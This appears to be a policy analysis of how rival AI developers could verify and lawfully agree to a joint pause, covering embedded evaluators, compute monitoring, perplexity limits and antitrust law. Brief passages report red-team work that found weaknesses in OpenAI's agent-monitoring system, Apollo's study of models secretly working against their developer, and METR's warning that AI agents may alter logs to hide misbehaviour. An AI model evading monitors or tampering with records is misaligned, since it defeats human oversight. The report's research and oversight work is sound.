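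The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure would make it harder to verify a joint pause. Employees would probably be less candid in front of a colleague sent to watch, and rivals that agree to pause together need someone who can check them all. METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI too, so any such ban evidently doesn't cover whole organisations, but it could still keep METR's two teams from sharing what they find.

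The companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out at length:

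| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader assessment of monitoring not yet settled |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
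| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These evaluators will see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which is more than outsiders usually get. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff the company hasn't approved. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

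Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often also approve who is on the evaluators' teams. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A promise to hold back is such a commitment. METR could presumably tell if the run it is examining continued during a pause, but it has no mandate to look for other runs.

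### What METR has found

METR's most informative report so far, published on 5 November, came from an earlier investigation, which Anthropic says is separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

Someone enforcing a limit on the rate of improvement would have to measure something close to this. Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall range was wider, at 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic had promised to go no faster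 than 1.5 times its old pace, METR could not have been sure that the company had broken the promise, even after a year of scores and 11 weeks inside the company.

Nobody could have made this estimate properly from public information. METR examined three unreleased models, which had finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The public learned about the earliest one at least 13 weeks after its training ended. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models could have argued that Anthropic's pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

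Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders who want slower progress have some reason to accept that argument, but without the evidence they are relying heavily on METR's judgement.

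The report also revealed a disagreement about whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own policy. Anthropic plans to take certain security and monitoring steps before its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it had not reached that point, but METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it already had after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. Developers that tie a pause to a threshold like this will need to agree in advance on who decides when a company has crossed it.

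METR has also helped test the records that a check on internal use would rely on. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported finding several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, after spending three weeks trying to defeat it. METR has separately warned that AI systems may start to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. An evaluator reading a company's logs may therefore have to ask whether a person or an AI agent has changed them.

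### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Both put outsiders in the building every day, but bank examiners have much more power. In the United States, they work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records. The bank can't choose them or send them away, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has no power beyond publishing what it finds, though it has more freedom to publish than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential.

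Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects the six people from METR to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He still prefers the arrangement to none, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

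An earlier investigation supports Krell's concern. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood for two days, later extended to six days over three visits. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often missed key details or was wrong.

More examiners do not guarantee better supervision, though. When JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London in 2012, one federal regulator alone had roughly 65 examiners based at the bank. Six people may also be enough for a narrower job, such as checking whether a company has started a large training run. They could do that by looking through a list of the biggest computing jobs every few days, provided the list was complete, whereas they would have to read thousands of documents to judge whether the company's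 safety practices work.

During the investigation at OpenAI, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got, but a company that wanted to hide a training run would be less forthcoming.

Developers choose their own evaluators, and this problem may be harder to fix. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their OpenAI report, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

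METR has nevertheless publicly criticized one of its hosts. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it wrote of Anthropic's February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic still gave it employee-level access five months later. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It therefore depends on developers more for access than for money. Letting Birch choose some of the evaluators who work at Alder, as Kydd's theory of biased mediators suggests, would reduce this dependence. No developer is known to have offered a rival that choice.

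### Monitoring computing power

Inspectors could also monitor developers' chips. Suppose Alder and Birch agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. If Alder has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would reach the limit in about 29 days. With a tenth as many chips, it would need more than nine months. A company can therefore hide a large run by using fewer chips, but the run will take much longer.

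Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and roughly how much electricity it can use, but not what its chips are computing. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. But the cloud company may also compete with the customer, as Google does with Anthropic, so the customer may not want it to know more.

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a more thorough system:

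1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, in a form that inspectors can check later.
2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove how it produced the models in the snapshots.
3. Authorities keep track of who buys advanced chips, so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock.

Frontier developers aren't known to use anything like this. It would also have trouble with reinforcement learning, because a model being trained that way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers.

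Even a perfect count of operations would miss improvements in method. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, a run at half of Alder's limit would produce the model that the limit was supposed to prevent. METR's November report suggests that this is a serious weakness. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so inspectors who watched only the growth in computing power would have missed the doubling in pace.

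### Employees who speak up

Secrets are hard to keep in a company where many people think racing is dangerous. If 200 employees knew about a forbidden training run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. If fear of losing their jobs reduced each person's chance to 0.2%, that chance would fall to 33%. Employees who work together influence one another, so the true figure could be lower.

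OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. Mowshowitz says the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate sharing of information with outside safety researchers. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now be less willing to talk to an evaluator for fear of being dismissed.

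Private interviews would help, and METR proposed them as a general standard the day before its arrangement with Anthropic became public. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are much less suitable for whistleblowers, because employees OpenAI hasn't approved can't talk to Apollo in depth without the company knowing.

Employees can expose cheating that no inspector thought to look for, but nobody can predict when they will come forward, so a rival can't treat their silence as proof that a company is complying. California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law, but a training run that broke only a private agreement between companies might not count as either. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for evaluators to be protected from retaliation too.

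### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting what models can do instead of how much computing power goes into them. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen.

Suppose a model predicts four tokens of a text, one at a time, and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, the four values are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. Its perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

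In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives GPT-3.5 a score of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as replacing the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

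An inspector could apply such a limit before a model was finished, because developers can track this score while pretraining is still going on. It would also count improvements in pretraining methods that a limit on computing power misses. But Pachocki lists four difficulties with using it as a shared measure:

- Companies train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare.
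- Predicting text is not a task anyone cares about in itself.
- The score leaves out advances made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without improving its perplexity.
- Some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how low the score can go. As models approach that floor, smaller gains in the score will mean larger leaps in ability.

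The way a company divides text into tokens also affects its score. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models predict the same page equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 80 for each. If Alder's system divides the page into 100 tokens and Birch's into 80, Alder scores 0.80 and Birch 1.00, so Birch looks further from the limit although the models are equally good. The companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would still need a test text that neither had trained on. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Other developers have not published comparable figures. A mediator could keep a secret text for everyone, but an embedded evaluator would have to make sure that each company tested its best model.

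Perplexity's omission of later training is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore hardly have slowed OpenAI while its models improved enormously. Pachocki himself proposes using other measurements alongside it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify the safety milestone.

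### What could be verified today

The delays here are rough estimates, and they assume that a company cooperates with its evaluators:

| Promise | Best available check | Delay before rivals know | Could outsiders verify it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public release | Looking at what is on sale | Hours | Yes |
| No large pretraining run | Evaluators with complete job records | Days if they may report at once, otherwise weeks or months | Yes, but only from inside |
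| No large reinforcement learning run | The same, plus a look at what each job does | Somewhat longer | Probably, from inside |
| No internal use for a set time | Usage logs and private interviews | Weeks | Only partly |
| A limit on perplexity | A common test on every new model | Days once the test exists | No |
| A limit on the rate of improvement | The same tests on all internal models | About a year | Only if the change is large |
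| A limit on the share of computing power spent on capabilities research | Job records and expert judgement | Months | No, because the purpose of research is often unclear |

A pause in large training runs at Anthropic and OpenAI would be the easiest of the serious promises to verify, since METR already has staff at one company and an agreement with the other. Both companies would have to show METR the records for all their chips, including rented ones, and let METR publish a short statement every week on whether a forbidden run had started, without waiting for redactions. OpenAI took three weeks to publish its account of restarting training in October, so a weekly statement would cut the delay by about two-thirds. The weekly statement should also be easier to negotiate than the right to publish a full report, because a yes or no reveals very little about how a company trains its models.

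Other American developers might also accept a common evaluator. Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise was a one-month pilot on the risks from AI agents, and SpaceXAI did not take part.

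## May competing developers lawfully agree to slow down?

Even if METR could verify a joint pause by Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies' promise to each other might be illegal. Competition (antitrust) law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint pause looks a lot like such an agreement.

### How American law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would cover most business contracts. It also applies only to agreements, so Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, can each delay a model for as long as they like if each decides alone.

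Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without considering any justification. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, because they almost always harm customers. If Alder and Birch agreed to serve fewer customers so that prices would rise, a court would condemn the agreement whatever their reasons.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. If Alder and Birch jointly built a tool for finding security flaws, they would stop competing over such tools, but they might produce a better one than either could alone.

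Rivals may also accept ancillary restraints, which are limits that serve a lawful joint project. If Alder sells its translation business to Birch, Alder can usually promise not to start a competing one for a few years, since otherwise it could win back the customers Birch paid for. The restraint has to be reasonably necessary to the project and can't be the project's main purpose.

Anyone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss. If customers proved that a joint three-month delay had cost them $2 billion, they would be owed $6 billion and could collect all of it from Alder. Proving the loss would be hard, because nobody knows what the delayed model would have done or cost. But Clubic notes that even an investigation that finds nothing can last years, require millions of pages of documents and force executives to testify.

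### Findings, tests and delays

Sharing safety findings is usually the least risky kind of cooperation. If Alder tells Birch about a trick that makes models ignore their instructions, both can fix the problem and their customers get better products. The risk is that findings can also reveal competitive information. If Alder warns Birch that Alder's next model can break into banks and will be ready in March, Birch also learns how hard it needs to compete. Alder could leave out the date, or send the warning through Crane, the independent auditor.

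A common safety test would normally fall under the rule of reason, but companies can use a safety standard to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from an antitrust suit by a plastic-pipe maker. A test for AI models could do similar harm if Alder and Birch chose a threshold that their own models met but a cheaper rival's could not. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* likewise argues that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when competitors' models reach the market.

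An agreement to delay the next model is much riskier. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat it as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects such agreements. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers have weakened their case by talking about slowing down when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. That emphasis would help only if the protocols were a real project and the delay was necessary to it.

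Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but developers would take a large risk by relying on that.

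The legal risk also depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead considers three versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a dangerous test result makes several developers pause. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low. A formal agreement between developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

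A court might find an agreement between companies even if they signed only separate contracts. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to restrict cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another, because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan needed their cooperation. Alder and Birch would need similar knowledge to solve their assurance problem. The more clearly Crane tells each company that the other will pause, the stronger the evidence of an agreement.

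Public conditional commitments carry some risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, accused the advertising company Valassis of inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to set out terms for ending a price war. The company settled, so no court ruled on the accusation. The FTC could take a similar view of a public offer to stop training if Birch also stops, although a safety pause would be easier to defend than higher prices.

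### The carmakers' agreement on cleaner exhaust

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, about $1 billion, over an agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler had also taken part but paid nothing because it had reported the others.

The agreement concerned AdBlue, a fluid that helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides in exhaust into nitrogen and water. Using more of it can make exhaust cleaner, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also told each other how much fluid they expected cars to use. Each company could then be confident that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

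The companies had not fixed prices. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software.

If Alder and Birch jointly developed software to monitor AI agents, their work would resemble the carmakers' lawful work, but an agreement that neither would monitor more than 10% of its agents' actions would repeat the carmakers' offence. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, similarly warns that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could be illegal, according to Clubic. A shared safety rule should therefore set a minimum that each developer is free to exceed. The minimum standards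 that signatories of the White House accord plan to have by the end of January could meet this condition.

The carmakers' case shows that an agreement to limit technical progress can be a serious offence in itself, and greater capability is the kind of progress that AI customers pay for. But it doesn't show that a joint pause would be illegal. The carmakers held back a public benefit, while developers would hold back something they consider dangerous. The carmakers also settled, and EU law lets companies defend an agreement by showing that consumers share in benefits that outweigh the harm.

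American authorities have pursued carmakers over similar conduct. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled that year. In 2019 it investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. It dropped the case within months, but companies that accept tougher standards evidently may still be investigated by a government that opposes those standards.

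### Ways to get legal protection

| Route | What it could protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A specific plan, against a Justice Department lawsuit | Private and state lawsuits |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Sharing technical information about threats | Agreements on pace or release dates |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, with lower damages | Limits on each company's own research |
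| New statutory exemption | Whatever Congress lists | Everything else |
| Government-led coordination | Obeying a legal order, or a formally approved agreement | Agreements that officials merely encourage |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In July 2020 it cleared six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make Covid-19 antibody treatments, but not about prices. Such a letter may influence a court but doesn't bind one, and the department can later change its mind.

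In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical cybersecurity information, such as the signs of an attack, was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of the project in time pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit. In the earlier example, they would owe $2 billion instead of $6 billion. But the Act doesn't cover most restrictions on members' research outside the project, which is what a pause would restrict. It also protects standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part. The law firm Holland & Knight says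 the Act offers "only partial protection" for pacing agreements.

Companies also used to have broader guidance. Under guidelines from 2000, the agencies would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Joint safety research by Anthropic and OpenAI might have qualified, given the work at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, but a per se illegal agreement would not have. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026).

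Congress could go further and pass an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. It would not cover an agreement to delay a model. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year.

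The government could also take over the coordination. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. A less drastic option is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and formally approved. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Informal approval is not enough. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that even tacit approval would not have protected them. Developers therefore can't assume that a pause agreed at one of the White House accord's regular meetings would be legal.

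### The argument over a waiver

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, replied that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. They may have been talking about different things, since the companies' discussions seemed to be about safety cooperation in general, whereas Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. A waiver for conversations would not clearly protect an agreement on such limits, so Amodei may have needed a broader waiver than the one he requested.

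FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward thought existing law could accommodate safety coordination, but offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He also mentioned the 2014 statement as a possible model.

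Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. His second point doesn't address Amodei's worry about rivals that keep racing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

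The agencies are not known to have issued guidance on AI safety agreements between October and early December. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance, including quick replies to requests for business review letters. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, but the panelists held a wide range of political views.

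Congress looks unlikely to pass a broad antitrust exemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and that several incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate technology companies. They may be more willing to impose limits on developers than to let developers agree on limits among themselves.

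### Does safety coordination protect incumbents?

David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using the exemption as a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez of Cohere argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that strict rules could hold back open-source models, which may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic.

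A joint pause can be profitable even for companies that care nothing about safety. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to win the other's customers. If both wait a year, neither loses customers to the other and both postpone the expense. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the pause alone whether the companies are worried about safety or profits.

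But if only the leaders pause, smaller developers can catch up and take their customers. Amodei made a similar point on X about regulation, saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Fortune, 2026). The charge is stronger when the leaders also want rules that make it expensive for newcomers to compete, the combination that alarmed Ferguson.

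Sacks argues that the rules Amodei wants impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 40% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend only 0.04%. Anthropic's June framework addresses this by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million. A company just above that limit would spend about 4% of its revenue, which is bearable but still about 100 times the share that the $50 billion company would spend.

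The two sides also disagree about which models the rules would cover. Sacks says Anthropic is lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of what frontier models now use, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. He fears that a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would face all the rules. It would not if Anthropic's draft bill kept the framework's revenue and spending thresholds, so those matter more to small companies than the training threshold does.

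The charge is therefore fairly weak against a short pause by the few largest developers that leaves everyone else free to continue, but stronger against permanent standards that the same companies write. Developers could make either proposal easier to trust by letting an independent body choose the tests, keeping prices out of their discussions and setting an end date for any exemption.

### Is the law the real obstacle?

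Competition law does not seem to be much of an obstacle to sharing safety findings and developing common tests, although it is cited as one. Current and former enforcers say that existing law allows properly designed safety work, and three of the largest developers were discussing safety without a waiver. A binding agreement to delay models would face a more serious legal obstacle. A careful company lawyer would advise against signing one without government protection, and even an American exemption would not bind the European Commission.

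But antitrust law isn't why developers haven't settled what would trigger or end a joint pause. Each could publish its own proposal without agreeing to anything, ideally after a lawyer has checked that it doesn't read like an invitation to collude. Antitrust law also doesn't prevent a developer from delaying its own models for more than six weeks, although competition might.

To show that the law prevents them from pausing together, developers could draft an agreement and ask the Justice Department to review it before anyone signs. The draft would have to name the companies, the training runs, the dates and the evaluator. If the department said it would sue, the companies could reasonably blame the law and ask Congress to change it. No developer is known to have submitted such a draft, although Woodward offered to meet them in September.

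## Can restraint last if some developers or governments stay out?

A lawful agreement would still bind only the companies that signed it. Everyone else could keep training while the signatories' lead shrank. How long the signatories could tolerate that depends largely on how far behind the outsiders are.

### What a pause does to a lead

Suppose the two leading developers, Alder and Birch, stop improving their models for P months, while an outsider, Dogwood, keeps improving its own at the pace the leaders had been keeping. If Dogwood starts L months behind, the leaders' lead after the pause is L − P months. If P is greater than L, Dogwood has overtaken them.

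| How far behind Dogwood starts | After 6 weeks | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| 12 months | 10.5 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The first row is roughly the position of a close American rival. The other two rows match an estimate by Amodei. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the American lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed by six to seven months, at least in cybersecurity.

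With a lead of six months or more over Chinese developers, the leading companies would keep at least half of it through a joint three-month pause, but they could lose their whole lead over an American company that stayed out. Google was within a few points of the top of Epoch's index in October, so it would probably take the lead soon after Anthropic and OpenAI paused. The smallest workable group for a pause of more than a few weeks seems to be these three companies.

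Pacing uses up a lead more slowly than a full pause does. Leaders that work at half speed for a year lose six months to an outsider at full speed. But Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than the lead he thinks American companies have over China. American companies could not gain that much time without falling behind unless something slowed the Chinese companies too.

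An outsider also limits how much time a pause can gain. Suppose the leaders are six months from a dangerous capability and Dogwood, the outsider, is nine months behind them, so it would get there in month 15. If the leaders pause for three months, they get there in month nine, and the world gains three months. If they pause for a year, Dogwood gets there first, and the world gains only nine months. Pausing for longer than the outsider's lag gains no more time and lets the outsider get there first.

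These calculations assume that Dogwood can match the leaders' usual pace, which may be too pessimistic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. An outsider still improving at the old pace would need about 12 months to make the progress Anthropic made in the last six. In that case the leaders have more time than the lag suggests, though outsiders can also use AI to speed up their research.

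Outsiders that learn from the leaders' models may also slow down, but not immediately, because a company nine months behind still has nine months' worth of better models to copy. Suppose Dogwood keeps up its full pace until it is three months behind, then drops to half speed because it has less left to copy. It would catch up after 12 months instead of nine. The leaders could make it slow down sooner by withholding their best models from the public, which is a reason to combine a pause in training with limits on release.

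Amodei wants to extend the American lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models better against theft and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei believes, particularly if the worry is that China would push the frontier forward itself, since catching up with a model someone else has built is easier than building the next one.

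### Paying a laggard with knowledge

The leaders could also give outsiders a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

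In the model, two states do AI research and one is ahead. Each discovery brings some ordinary benefit, and one eventually leads to transformative AI, which is worth a great deal to whichever state gets there first. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

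A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the size of the gap matters. Alder is ahead of Birch, and winning the race is worth 100. If Birch races, it gains 10 from its research along the way, and each company loses 5 from accidents caused by that research. Under the pact, Alder is certain to win, but it shares discoveries that are worth 25 to Birch and reduce Alder's advantage by 15.

| Birch's chance of winning a race | Birch gets from racing | Birch gets from the pact | Alder gets from racing | Alder gets from the pact | Result |
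|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (small gap) | 45 | 25 | 55 | 85 | Birch refuses |
| 15% (medium gap) | 20 | 25 | 80 | 85 | Both accept |
| 3% (large gap) | 8 | 25 | 92 | 85 | Alder refuses |

If the gap is small, Birch has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is large, Birch is so unlikely to win that Alder would rather let it race than share anything. Both accept a pact only if Birch's chance is between 10% and 20%. Stafford and Trager find this pattern when the rewards of coming first are high. In other cases, a large gap is enough to prevent a race. For example, if Birch's research earned nothing along the way, racing with a 3% chance of winning would be worth −2, and Birch would drop out without a pact.

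Paying Birch to stop might not work. If Alder paid everything in advance, Birch could take the money and race anyway. If Alder paid a little each year, it could stop once Birch had fallen too far behind to threaten it, and Birch would foresee this. Shared discoveries, by contrast, keep Birch close enough to start racing again if Alder breaks the pact. Stafford and Trager also find that such a pact doesn't require perfect monitoring by either side.

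The pact is limited as a way to slow AI because only the laggard stops. The leader has less reason to hurry but can still go as fast as it likes. The harmless and dangerous uses of a discovery may also be harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run a power station without the highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs, whereas a better training method probably helps with both ordinary products and the most dangerous models. A laggard that can already learn from the leader's models through distillation also has less reason to promise anything in return.

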